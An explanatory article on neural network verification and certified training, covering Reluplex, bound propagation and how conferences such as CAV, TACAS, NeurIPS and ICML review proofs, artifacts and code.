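# How publication incentives and artifact evaluation shape neural network verification research

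## What is neural network verification, and who publishes it?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network meets a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing runs the network on a finite number of inputs and can miss failures on the rest, whereas a proof covers the whole set. Interest grew in the 2010s, when engineers began to consider networks for aircraft and cars. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues also found that imperceptible changes to an image could alter how an accurate network classified it.

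Researchers publish neural network verification research at conferences in machine learning and in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Reviewers in the two fields look for different things in a paper, and this difference may affect which problems researchers choose and how far anyone can trust the resulting proofs.

### The problem

A network is a function $f$ that turns one list of numbers $x$ (pixel values, say, or sensor readings) into another list $f(x)$, often with one score for each possible answer. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the general problem with a condition $P$ on the inputs and a condition $Q$ on the outputs. The task is to decide whether

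$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

If $C$ is the set of inputs that satisfy $P$, the property holds if $f(x)$ satisfies $Q$ for every $x$ in $C$. A counterexample is an input in $C$ whose output violates $Q$. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property or find a counterexample.

Sometimes engineers can write the property down from knowledge of the application. A collision-avoidance network, for instance, should never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Nobody can write a comparable rule for what makes a picture show a cat. For image classifiers, researchers mostly study local robustness instead, which requires that no input within distance $\varepsilon$ of a given input $x_0$ changes the predicted class:

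$$\forall x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon:\quad \arg\max_j f(x')_j = \arg\max_j f(x_0)_j.$$

The distance is the largest change to any single number in the input, so each pixel value may rise or fall by at most $\varepsilon$. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) reduce the question to whether one number is above zero. For the class in question, $c$, that number is the smallest value of $f(x')_c - f(x')_j$ over all allowed inputs $x'$ and all other classes $j$. If it is above zero, the network predicts $c$ for every allowed input. A verifier can prove this by finding any lower bound above zero, without computing the exact value.

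### A small example

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, use a toy network with two inputs, $y = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, to explain how such limits arise. ReLU, a very common building block of networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Suppose both inputs lie in $[-1, 1]$ and the property is $y \ge 0$. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits on the values that the network can take. In its simplest form, with intervals, it runs as follows:

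- $x_1 + x_2$ lies in $[-1,1] + [-1,1] = [-2, 2]$.
- $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ therefore lies in $[0, 2]$.
- $y$ therefore lies in $2 - [0, 2] = [0, 2]$.

The lower end is 0, so $y \ge 0$ for every pair of inputs. The method is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. Each interval contains every value the network can produce at that point and may contain others.

Now change the property to $y \ge 1$. The interval $[0,2]$ does not prove it, and in fact it is false: $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ gives $y = 0$, a counterexample. But the interval alone does not reveal whether a property is false or the arithmetic is too crude to prove it. A second ReLU is enough to produce the crude case:

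$$y = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2).$$

At most one of the two ReLU terms can be positive at a time, so $y = 2 - |x_1 + x_2|$, which never falls below 0. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, so it treats both as able to reach 2 at once and returns $[-2, 2]$. The method is incomplete because it cannot settle whether $y \ge 0$, even though the property is true.

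A complete verifier always reaches an answer, given enough time, usually by splitting the problem into cases. If $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the intervals give $y \in [0, 2]$. If $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the result is the same. Together the two cases prove the property. But a network with $n$ ReLUs can require up to $2^n$ cases. As Mao and colleagues describe, leading verifiers first compute limits with a fast method and split only where those limits are too loose, which is called branch and bound.

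Many verifiers search for an input that violates the property, so they print "unsat" (no such input exists) when the property is proved and "sat" when it is disproved, which confuses newcomers. *NeuralSAT*, which follows this convention, also prints "unknown" and "timeout" for questions it leaves open. Even a complete method can time out, because its running time is always limited in practice.

### Reluplex and the formal-methods conferences

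The main formal-methods venues for this work are CAV (Computer Aided Verification), TACAS (Tools and Algorithms for the Construction and Analysis of Systems), FM (Formal Methods) and SAIV (Symposium on AI Verification). *Reluplex*, a founding paper of this line, appeared at CAV in 2017. In it, Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to verify 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks took up less than 3 megabytes and were candidates to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each had 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated tools had handled a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

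Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. During the search, the two values may temporarily be inconsistent with the ReLU function, and the algorithm repairs these inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases, trying each separately, only after repairing that ReLU five times. Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems with a four-hour limit. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Of four general-purpose logic solvers, two solved two problems each and two solved none.

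Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties. For two that concerned an intruder directly ahead, Reluplex proved that none of the 42 relevant networks would advise "clear of conflict". For another property it found a counterexample, which confirmed a mismatch with the original lookup table that simulations had already shown. It timed out on some questions. The 41 proofs it completed for the first property together took about 110 hours. Katz and colleagues proved that the algorithm, as a set of mathematical rules, is sound and complete. However, the program rounds numbers for speed, and they acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

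They also argued that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it efficiently. The argument translates 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three options, at least one of which must be true. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the values of a clause's options, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ equals 1 exactly when the clause holds. Adding these expressions for all $n$ clauses gives $n$ exactly when the whole formula holds, so asking whether the network can output $n$ is the same as asking whether the formula can be satisfied.

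The result stands, although the original proof had gaps. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange pointed out that Katz and colleagues had not shown that a violating input can always be short enough to write down and check efficiently. They also found a flaw in how the proof makes real-valued inputs behave like true and false. They repaired both and showed that the problem remains NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the opposite question, whether the property holds for all inputs, is coNP-hard for equally small networks.

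None of this proves that verification must take exponential time, because nobody has settled whether P equals NP. Some sharper lower limits on running time, such as those in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted that hypothesis, so those limits are no longer supported. This is unlikely to make verifiers faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined a similar algorithm from OpenAI and calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The exponential growth in computation that Mao and colleagues attribute to leading verifiers applies to existing programs, and a better method remains possible.

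### Certified training and the machine-learning conferences

The machine-learning line started from a different worry, that researchers kept breaking proposed defences against tiny adversarial changes to images. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, noted that many of the defences at the latest ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) had been broken before the review period ended. They wanted a guarantee against every attack within a stated distance, and thought exact solvers were too slow to provide one for networks of useful size. Their paper appeared in 2018 at ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). The second group of venues consists of ICML, NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR.

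Wong and Kolter replace each ReLU with a looser but simpler shape. If the input $\hat z$ of a ReLU lies between a negative limit $\ell$ and a positive limit $u$, they allow its output $z$ to take any value that satisfies

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z - \ell)}{u - \ell}.$$

On a graph this is a triangle that contains the true ReLU curve. It is tighter than an interval because it keeps the link between input and output. In the example with two ReLUs, the upper limits on the two terms are $1 + s/2$ and $1 - s/2$, where $s = x_1 + x_2$. They add up to 2, so $y \ge 0$ follows without any splitting. The method is sound, but it is incomplete because the slack in the triangles accumulates on larger networks and can prevent it from proving true properties.

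Its advantage is that it takes less computation. Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network gives a valid limit on the output, once the limits on each ReLU's input are known. This calculation was fast enough to repeat during training, so they trained the network to make the provable worst case as good as possible. Unlike Reluplex, which verifies a network as given, this approach, called certified training, changes the network so that its robustness is easier to prove.

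Results in this line usually come as two percentages. Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier also proves locally robust at a stated $\varepsilon$. Wong and Kolter reported the corresponding error rates for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

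| Training | Error on unmodified images | Error under the strongest attack tried | Provable limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| Certified | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

The second row corresponds to a natural accuracy of 98.20% and a certified accuracy of 94.18%. The gap between the attack's 4.11% and the provable 5.82% consists of images on which both the attack and the proof failed. A stronger verifier might prove some of these images robust, so certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as on the network. Training for this guarantee took about five hours on one graphics processor, which Wong and Kolter put at two to three orders of magnitude more than ordinary training.

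### One field, overlapping authors

Researchers in the two lines have borrowed from each other from the start. Wong and Kolter credit the triangle to Rüdiger Ehlers, who used it in an exact solver in a 2017 paper at a formal-methods symposium. Leading verifiers now combine bound propagation with the case-splitting of exact solvers.

SAIV exists partly to bring the two communities together. The *Preface* to its 2025 proceedings traces the symposium to two earlier workshops, FoMLAS and WOLVERINE. In SAIV's *2nd CfP* (2026), the organisers describe papers from the two areas as "dispersed across many conferences" and invite authors to present work that has appeared elsewhere. SAIV also hosts VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, which draws tools from both communities.

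Individual researchers also work across fields. Konstantin Kaulen, lead author of the 2026 paper on certified training, is also joint first author of the competition's latest report, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Christopher Brix's page on the site of a software verification group at RWTH Aachen lists papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer-security conference. The NeuralSAT team published one paper at FSE, a software-engineering conference, and presented a later version of *NeuralSAT* at CAV in 2025.

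Because authorship overlaps, it makes more sense to compare venues and their rules than two sets of people. CAV, for example, has tool papers and a committee that runs authors' software (artifact evaluation), while a certified-training paper at ICML competes mainly on certified accuracy. The overlap makes it harder to attribute such differences to researchers' training or temperament, but it does not isolate the effect of the rules, because authors also choose the venue that suits the work they already have.

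## What do formal-methods conferences reward, and what does artifact evaluation check?

CAV and TACAS accept tool papers, which present a piece of software as a result in its own right. Both conferences also expect a new verification method to come with evidence that it is correct, usually a mathematical proof of soundness. Few of their papers concern neural networks. ETAPS, the group of European conferences that includes TACAS, lists 56 accepted papers on its page *TACAS 2026*, and only one has a title about verifying neural networks. Developers of neural network verifiers therefore work under rules that the organisers wrote for verification software in general, and the rules on hardware fit their tools badly.

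### Paper categories

In its call for the 2026 conference, CAV (2025) set out four categories:

- Regular papers (up to 18 pages) present original research. Reviewers judge them on correctness, technical depth, significance, novelty, clarity and elegance.
- Short tool papers (10 pages) describe a useful tool or a new version of one. They need no new research, but authors should cite refereed work that backs up the tool's correctness and usefulness. CAV does not want very early tools that nobody has validated.
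- Short application papers (10 pages), a new category, put a published algorithm or theorem to practical use or extend a theorem.
- Industrial experience reports and case studies (10 pages) describe formal methods at work in a company or a new field, including what went wrong in the transfer.

TACAS also has four categories: research papers, case studies, regular tool papers and tool demonstrations. Its regular tool papers require more than CAV's short ones. Authors must explain which techniques are new, how they built the tool, and how it performs against other tools and its earlier versions. Companies should reveal enough for others to reproduce their key "tricks".

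TACAS and CAV have both recently made it easier to publish on an existing tool. For 2026, a TACAS demonstration paper had to present a new tool or apply an old one to a significant and novel case. ETAPS's *TACAS 2027* drops this requirement and requires only that the tool be valuable to the community. CAV's *Call for Papers* for 2027 allows tool papers 18 pages, the same as regular papers, and encourages reports of significant updates. It also replaces "elegance" with "transparency" in the criteria for regular papers. A team can therefore publish a year of improvements to its verifier without having proved a new theorem.

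Tool papers make up a substantial share of papers at some venues. FMCAD, a conference on formal methods in computer-aided design, accepted 70 of 224 submissions in 2026, and 24 of the 70 were tool or case-study papers. Participants in VNN-COMP (2026), a competition for neural network verifiers, can also publish a short peer-reviewed paper describing a tool or a benchmark, and can still submit a full paper on the same work to SAIV or CAV.

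### What a soundness proof covers

TACAS papers should support theorems with proofs, algorithms with evidence of correctness and acceptable performance, and experiments with access to the artifacts that produced the data. Reluplex, the 2017 verifier for collision-avoidance networks, came with a proof, as new algorithms usually do.

Katz and colleagues define Reluplex as a short list of rules. Each rule changes a record that holds the network's equations, a lower and an upper limit for every variable, and a trial value for every variable. The search branches whenever the algorithm splits a ReLU, and the algorithm reports the property as proved only if every branch ends in a contradiction. To show that such a report is always right, one has to show that no rule can discard a violating input. In outline, the argument takes the rules in turn:

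- Rewriting an equation keeps all its solutions. The algorithm may turn $x = y - z$ into $y = x + z$, and exactly the same values satisfy both.
- Tightening a limit removes only values that were already impossible. If $x = y - z$, $y \le 1$ and $z \ge 0$, then $x \le 1$.
- Splitting a ReLU covers every case, because its input is either at most 0 or at least 0.
- A branch ends only when its limits contradict each other, for instance if $x$ in this example must also be at least 2.

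No step loses a violating input. If every branch ends in a contradiction, there was no such input to begin with.

This proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program rounds numbers to about 16 digits. Exact arithmetic would usually take at least ten times as long. With rounding, $(1 + 10^{-17}) - 1$ comes out as 0 instead of $10^{-17}$. If this result is the factor that links $y$ to $x$, the program treats $y$ as having no influence on $x$ and may close a branch that contains a violating input.

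Katz and colleagues limited this risk with a regular check. After every 5,000 rewriting steps, the program calculates

$$\sum_{x_i \in \mathcal{B}_0} \Big| \alpha(x_i) - \sum_{x_j \notin \mathcal{B}_0} T_{0,ij}\, \alpha(x_j) \Big|.$$

Here $\alpha$ gives the current trial value of each variable, $T_0$ holds the coefficients of the original equations, and $\mathcal{B}_0$ is the set of variables for which those equations were solved. Without rounding error the sum would be 0. If it exceeds $10^{-6}$, the program rebuilds its equations from the originals, and most of the experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer. But the check covers only the current values, and the program does not reopen branches it has already closed.

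The proof also doesn't rule out programming mistakes, because it assumes that the code follows the rules. The code in this case included a modified copy of GLPK, an open-source solver for linear problems. Checking the proof would not reveal an error in those modifications or in the code that reads in the network.

It is also unclear how closely anyone checks such proofs before publication. Neither CAV nor TACAS requires reviewers to read appendices, where long proofs tend to go. Katz and colleagues put their soundness proof in the appendix to the extended version of their paper, right after the NP-completeness argument in which Sälzer and Lange later found gaps. The 2017 reviewers may have read both, but the paper's acceptance does not show that they did.

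### Artifact evaluation, step by step

Formal-methods conferences check software through artifact evaluation, in which people other than the authors run the program. Machine-learning conferences rely more on checklists that authors fill in about their own work. In a tutorial, Beyer and Winter (2025) trace artifact evaluation to the software-engineering conference FSE in 2011 and the programming-languages conference OOPSLA in 2013. The first committees asked whether an artifact was consistent with the paper, as complete as possible, well documented and easy to reuse.

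CAV's *Artifact Evaluation* page for 2026 describes a process that took six weeks from paper notification to badge:

1. Packaging (by April 27). Authors had ten days after hearing that CAV had accepted their paper. They uploaded a file with the software, a licence and instructions. The software usually comes as a Docker image or a virtual machine, which bundles a program with everything it needs so that it runs on someone else's computer. Authors also stated which badges they wanted.
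2. Smoke test (April 28 to May 3). Evaluators installed the artifact and ran a short trial. They recorded crashes and missing files, but did not yet check any claim from the paper.
3. Repairs (May 4 to 8). Authors fixed the technical problems and uploaded a new version.
4. Full review (May 9 to 24). At least two committee members read the paper, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper's claims. They could put questions to the authors during this time.

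The evaluators don't need to know the subject. CAV tells authors to write instructions that any computer science graduate who can use a command line could follow. This works because evaluators judge how well the artifact supports the paper's claims and leave the novelty and significance of those claims to others, according to the reviewer instructions on the *Artifact Evaluation* page of SPIN, a symposium on checking software models. SPIN also tells evaluators to compare trends and ignore small differences in the numbers, since computers vary in speed.

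CAV awards three badges, which appear on the paper's first page. The Available badge requires the artifact to be in a public archive that gives it a DOI, a permanent identifier. Code that is only on GitHub, where Katz and colleagues put Reluplex, does not qualify under the current CAV or TACAS rules. The licence must let anyone run and examine the artifact, but it may forbid them to modify it or try it on other benchmarks. A verifier could therefore earn the badge even if its licence forbids testing it on new networks.

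The Functional badge is for artifacts that are documented, consistent with the paper, complete and "exercisable", meaning the evaluators can run them. At CAV, a compiled program with one script and the benchmarks is formally sufficient. A Functional artifact may therefore not include source code that someone could check for soundness errors.

To earn the Reusable badge, an artifact must meet all the Functional criteria, qualify for Available, and clear a "significantly higher bar". Evaluators ask whether the licence allows reuse, whether the libraries are up to date, whether the instructions go beyond the paper's experiments, and whether the tool runs outside the supplied image. They also ask for either open source code or documented interfaces, so releasing the source is not strictly necessary even for this badge.

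### When a tool paper needs an artifact

CAV has changed its artifact rules for tool papers several times. Its *Artifact Evaluation* page for 2020 required authors to submit the artifact with the paper. By 2022, CAV asked for the artifact only after provisionally accepting the paper, and made final acceptance conditional on the evaluation. CAV kept that rule in 2024, and its *Artifact Evaluation* page for 2025 required artifacts to reach at least the Functional level.

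The 2026 organisers then dropped the requirement, so no category needed an artifact. Evaluation results could not affect the decision on a paper. Authors still faced some pressure, because they had to declare at submission whether they planned to provide an artifact, and CAV passed the answer on to reviewers, who could take a "no" into account. Authors who promised an artifact and did not deliver one had to explain why.

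CAV has reversed its policy again for 2027, and a tool paper must pass both the paper review and the artifact evaluation. Authors who cannot supply an artifact may apply for an exemption when they submit the paper, but the chairs grant it only in exceptional cases.

CAV gives no reason for either change. Workload may explain the first, since the same call introduced a two-stage paper review "owing to the increasing number of submissions". The format of tool papers may also have played a part, since the rule lapsed in the year when they were short and returned when they became full-length. Both explanations are guesses. Any difference between the tool papers of 2025, 2026 and 2027 would be hard to attribute to the requirement, because CAV also changed its criteria for tool papers in those years.

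Other conferences have different rules. SPIN follows the stricter model, according to its *Artifact Evaluation* page for authors. FM's *Call for Artifact Evaluation* encourages authors to submit artifacts and offers a prize for distinguished ones. HSCC, a conference on systems that combine software with physical processes, invites authors to a "repeatability evaluation" after accepting their papers.

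| Conference | Who must submit an artifact | Effect on the paper |
|---|---|---|
| CAV 2025 | Authors of tool papers | No acceptance without Functional |
| CAV 2026 | Nobody | None |
| CAV 2027 | Authors of tool papers, with rare exemptions | No acceptance without passing |
| ETAPS (TACAS 2026) | Authors of both kinds of tool paper | Reviewers consider the result |
| SPIN 2026 | Authors of full tool papers | No acceptance without Functional |
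| FM 2026 | Nobody | None, as evaluation follows acceptance |
| HSCC 2026 | Nobody | None, as evaluation follows acceptance |

Artifact evaluation carries more weight at TACAS than it appears to in the table because of its timing. For 2026, tool-paper authors submitted their artifacts two weeks after the paper, and the committee tested them while the paper was still under review. The organisers expected these artifacts to meet the standard for both Functional and Available. ETAPS confirms in its joint call for 2027 that the outcome will count towards the decision on the paper.

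Such variation is common outside formal methods too. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys*, by D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues, describes processes in computer systems research that differ between venues and even between editions of one venue. Readers can therefore learn little from a missing badge unless they know that year's rule. Every CAV tool paper from 2025 should have a Functional badge, but one from 2026 may lack it just because its authors were too busy that April to submit an artifact.

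### What a badge leaves untested

If a verifier has a bug that makes it report a false property as proved, it will normally make the same mistake on an evaluator's computer. The output then matches the paper, and the artifact passes. Evaluators would notice the bug only if they had an independent way of knowing the right answer.

In 2025, CAV required authors to describe how they had tested their tool's correctness, for example by comparing its output with that of other tools, and evaluators checked that the description was there. CAV's own criteria for 2026 no longer include this requirement, but they refer authors to the general criteria of the ACM, a professional association for computing. OOPSLA's *Call for Artifacts* summarises the ACM criteria as including evidence of verification and validation.

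The same call excludes proofs on paper from evaluation because the committee "lacks the time and expertise" to review them carefully. It accepts proofs that a computer can check, which should come with commands that count any unproved steps. Most soundness proofs for verifiers are on paper. Reviewers of the paper may read the proof, and artifact evaluators run the program, but neither group has to check that the program does what the proof assumes. Errors there could go unnoticed, and a later section covers those that researchers have found in published verifiers.

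Evaluators may also check only part of the results when experiments take a long time. CAV suggests that authors provide a representative subset that runs in about eight hours on a laptop. Katz and colleagues list running times that add up to about 244 hours for the completed checks of their ten main properties. Eight hours would have covered all 42 proofs for one of the two properties about an intruder directly ahead (7.8 hours) and almost nothing else. Another property took 50 hours on a single network. Such results are the hardest to repeat, and because they involve the most arithmetic, rounding errors have the most opportunity to accumulate in them. Evaluators with the time and hardware may still run the full set, but readers can't tell from the badge whether anyone did.

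Many neural network verifiers are also hard for evaluators to run, because they compute bounds on a graphics processor (GPU) and pass difficult cases to a commercial solver such as Gurobi. Others run inside MATLAB. CAV counts GPUs as non-standard hardware and MATLAB as software that authors may not be able to distribute. It suggests that authors replace the commercial program with a free one (such as GNU Octave for MATLAB), let evaluators enter their own licence key, or leave out the affected cases.

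Each workaround changes what the evaluators test. If a verifier with a limit of five minutes per question runs 20 times slower without a GPU, a proof that took 30 seconds takes ten minutes, so the evaluator sees a timeout where the paper reports a success. Raising the limit would help with that question but leave time for fewer others, and eight hours already fits only 96 questions that run the full five minutes. Replacing Gurobi with GLPK would slow the tool further and leave the code that calls Gurobi untested. Rounding can also differ, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from a laptop's processor. An evaluator without a GPU would miss a mistake that appears only on one.

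CAV acknowledges that if the changes are so large that the results no longer follow the trends in the paper, the committee cannot award the Functional badge, "despite the best intentions on both sides". A sound and useful GPU verifier could therefore fail because reviewers lack the hardware. ETAPS lets TACAS authors who need GPUs, computing clusters or restrictive licences ask to be excused from submitting the artifact, from using the standard virtual machine, or from earning both badges. These exemptions protect authors but also remove the check. The best solution is probably one that OOPSLA reports from earlier years, in which authors paid for a cloud computer with the right hardware and reviewers used it anonymously, so they could run the program as the paper describes it.

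### Studies of whether artifact evaluation works

Research on the effects of artifact evaluation comes mainly from software engineering and programming languages. These fields overlap with formal methods, and Beyer and Winter include CAV among the conferences that adopted the practice. But the studies do not examine neural network verifiers separately, and they mostly measure whether people share, find or cite artifacts, not whether evaluated tools give fewer wrong answers.

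Many authors submit artifacts when a conference evaluates them. *Crowdsourcing the State of the Art(ifacts)* (2021) reports on two programming-languages conferences, where 61 of 77 papers offered artifacts at PLDI in 2020 and all 20 research papers did so at ECOOP in 2021. Most artifacts also pass. At OOPSLA, almost all earn at least one badge, because the committee tries to help authors repair what is broken. With pass rates that high, a badge mainly shows that a paper's authors submitted an artifact, and it is much less useful for comparing two submitted artifacts.

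Artifact evaluators share no general threshold for quality, according to a survey that Hermann, Winter and Siegmund first published in 2020 and summarise in *Community Expectations for Research Artifacts and Evaluation Processes* (2023). According to the survey's companion page, *artifact survey*, they addressed everyone who had served on an evaluation committee at a major conference in these fields since 2011, and compared the answers with the conferences' published calls and guidelines. Committee members had specific expectations for particular types of artifact, but the calls often did not communicate them. Members also used terms such as "replicability" inconsistently, though replicability is the main purpose of artifact evaluation. A Functional badge from one committee may therefore not be equivalent to a Functional badge from another. *Crowdsourcing the State of the Art(ifacts)* adds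 that evaluators can find it hard to tell "functional" from "reusable", and that some committees ignore the lower badge.

Reuse is harder to establish. The same paper describes a search of the ACM's digital library for software-engineering artifacts from 2015 to 2020. Most had no recorded reuse in a replication or reproduction, and the paper proposes calling an artifact reusable only after someone has reused it. The search probably undercounts reuse, because researchers who run an old verifier as a baseline rarely register this as a replication. Still, the results don't support the idea that a Reusable badge predicts reuse.

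Artifacts also decay after evaluation. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) found broken links for up to about a third of artifacts in 2017. Those on personal websites and temporary drives disappeared far more often than those on GitHub or the archive Zenodo, which supports requiring a permanent archive for the Available badge. But a DOI only preserves the file and doesn't keep the program compatible with newer libraries. The study concludes that one examination before the conference is not enough. It recommends rechecking valuable artifacts at regular intervals, which none of the calls for CAV, TACAS, SPIN, FM or HSCC provides for.

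The evidence on whether sharing artifacts increases citations is mixed. *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research* (2020) discusses a study by Heumüller and colleagues of papers published between 2007 and 2017 at ICSE, the main software-engineering conference. The study found a small positive correlation between linking to an artifact and the number of citations. *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (2022), by Winter, Timperley and colleagues, found that articles with artifacts were not generally more visible than others. Neither result isolates the effect of evaluation. Authors with strong results or more staff may be more willing to release software, and their papers might attract more citations anyway. If artifacts bring few or no extra citations, requiring an artifact for acceptance gives authors a much stronger reason to prepare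 one than the hope of being cited.

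## What do machine-learning conferences reward, and what do they check?

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR ask reviewers to look for correct, original and significant work, and none of them requires a record result for acceptance. In certified training, though, researchers mainly compare methods by certified accuracy, and the easiest way to argue that a paper is significant is to report a higher one. Reviewers may inspect the code used to produce the result, but the main tracks don't require anyone to run it.

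### Written rules on novelty and best results

ICLR has the clearest rule. It told its 2026 reviewers not to reject a paper solely for lacking state-of-the-art results (results that match or beat the best published so far). A paper can instead contribute new and relevant knowledge, whether empirical, theoretical or useful to practitioners.

NeurIPS offers a similar assurance only to some authors. For 2026, authors had to choose one of five contribution types, and reviewers interpreted the four criteria (quality, clarity, significance and originality) in light of that choice. Theory papers do not need to outperform existing methods or include experiments. "General" papers, the type NeurIPS expects most authors to choose, get no such exemption. When reviewers assess their significance, they consider, among other things, whether the paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work did.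 Negative results have their own type, but they must be surprising and meet a high standard.

In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS tells area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, to encourage risk and to accept that new approaches cannot match the best results at first. NeurIPS also admits there that unfashionable subjects often do not get fair treatment. Its *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* had the same four criteria, but not the contribution types or any statement on state-of-the-art results.

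ICML's reviewer instructions for 2025 and 2026 have no such statement either. For 2026, ICML asks reviewers to consider whether even modest improvements could open new directions or be useful in practice. It also asks them to rate "soundness" separately from impact. ICML calls a paper sound if its claims are correct and well supported, which differs from the soundness of a verifier.

These rules still let a reviewer count a weak result against a paper. ICLR's phrase "by itself" allows this, and so do the scoring scales. In 2026, the NeurIPS and ICML scales both list limited evaluation as an example of a weakness that can hold a paper at 4 out of 6, and weak evaluation as an example of a reason for a 2. Anyone submitting a certified-training paper therefore has good reason to report results on several datasets, even if one would be enough to demonstrate the idea.

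### Evidence on practice

It is harder to establish how reviewers apply these rules. ICLR publishes two old reviews as examples of good reviewing. The favourable reviewer credits a new algorithm for outperforming others, then questions a step in a proof on page 18. The unfavourable reviewer objects mainly to weak justification and unclear experiments, but also points out that an older method did better on one video game. Both reviewers consider performance, but neither relies on it alone. Because ICLR chose these reviews as models, they may be much more careful than typical ones.

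In a 2022 study of highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers, Abeba Birhane and colleagues found that performance was among the values authors invoked most often, along with generalisation, efficiency and novelty. This suggests that influential authors consider performance persuasive, but it does not show why reviewers accepted their papers, and highly cited papers are not typical submissions.

Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers in certified training had mostly adjusted the training settings by hand until a single configuration compared well with the best published result. Most papers did not disclose what the researchers were optimising for or how. The researchers may have expected reviewers to want record results, or they may have wanted to show their method at its best, and readers cannot tell which from the published tables.

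### Checklists and code

In 2019, NeurIPS ran a reproducibility programme that Joelle Pineau and colleagues later described. It combined a policy on code submission, a checklist for authors and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers. The checklist and the code policy are still part of the NeurIPS rules.

NeurIPS rejects any 2026 submission that lacks the checklist. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each question and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Among other things, the questions cover the paper's claims, limitations and proofs, and whether readers have enough information and code to reproduce the experiments. A justified "no" is generally acceptable. Authors don't have to release code unless it is central to the contribution, but they must provide some reasonable way to reproduce the work. For a new algorithm, a clear description can be enough.

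Reviewers consider the answers, but authors assess their own papers. One question is whether every theoretical result has a complete and correct proof. An author who has overlooked a mistake in a soundness proof will answer "yes" in good faith.

If a main contribution depends on an experiment, NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to submit the code, ideally in a form that runs without additions. It accepts an explanation that the code needs special hardware, a commercial solver or MATLAB, provided that the missing software does not contain the algorithm the authors claim as their contribution. Many neural network verifiers have these dependencies. Unlike NeurIPS reviewers, CAV's artifact evaluators have to find a way around them before they can award a Functional badge.

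ICML also encourages authors to submit code and considers its availability when deciding on papers, but reviewers don't have to look at the code or the appendices. ICLR 2027 encourages authors to include code and a paragraph on reproducibility, and it doesn't require reviewers to open the supplementary material either.

| Main track | Rule on state-of-the-art results | Code | Must reviewers read supplements? |
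|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Theory papers need not compete | Encouraged | No |
| ICML 2026 | None, but modest improvements can count | Encouraged, and considered in the decision | No |
| ICLR 2026 (code rules from 2027) | Their absence alone is no reason to reject | Encouraged | No |

A soundness proof in an appendix can go unread at NeurIPS and ICML, as it can at CAV and TACAS. Reviewers at the two machine-learning conferences also rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and they may give a 3 without having checked the mathematics carefully.

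### Does anyone run the code?

Some reviewers probably run submitted code. NeurIPS advises those who plan to do so to isolate the code from the rest of their computer, because nobody has vetted it for security. But none of the three main tracks requires reviewers to run anything or to report whether they did.

Among machine-learning conferences, ICML came closest to recording what reviewers check. In 2025, it asked them which proofs and which experimental designs or analyses they had checked, and which parts of the supplementary material they had reviewed. Reviewers could answer all three questions without running a program, and ICML dropped the questions from its 2026 form. ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so readers can still look up what the reviewers of an accepted 2025 paper said they had checked, which an artifact badge doesn't show in comparable detail.

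It would usually be unrealistic for reviewers to repeat a whole certified-training experiment. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 test images, and Mao and colleagues allowed their verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. If every image took that long, one machine would need about 116 days, on top of the time for training. Most images take much less, but ICML gave its 2026 reviewers only four weeks for all their papers. Reviewers could more realistically take a paper's trained network and verify 50 images chosen at random, which would take at most 14 hours at the same limit. This would catch a badly wrong number, but not a difference of one percentage point.

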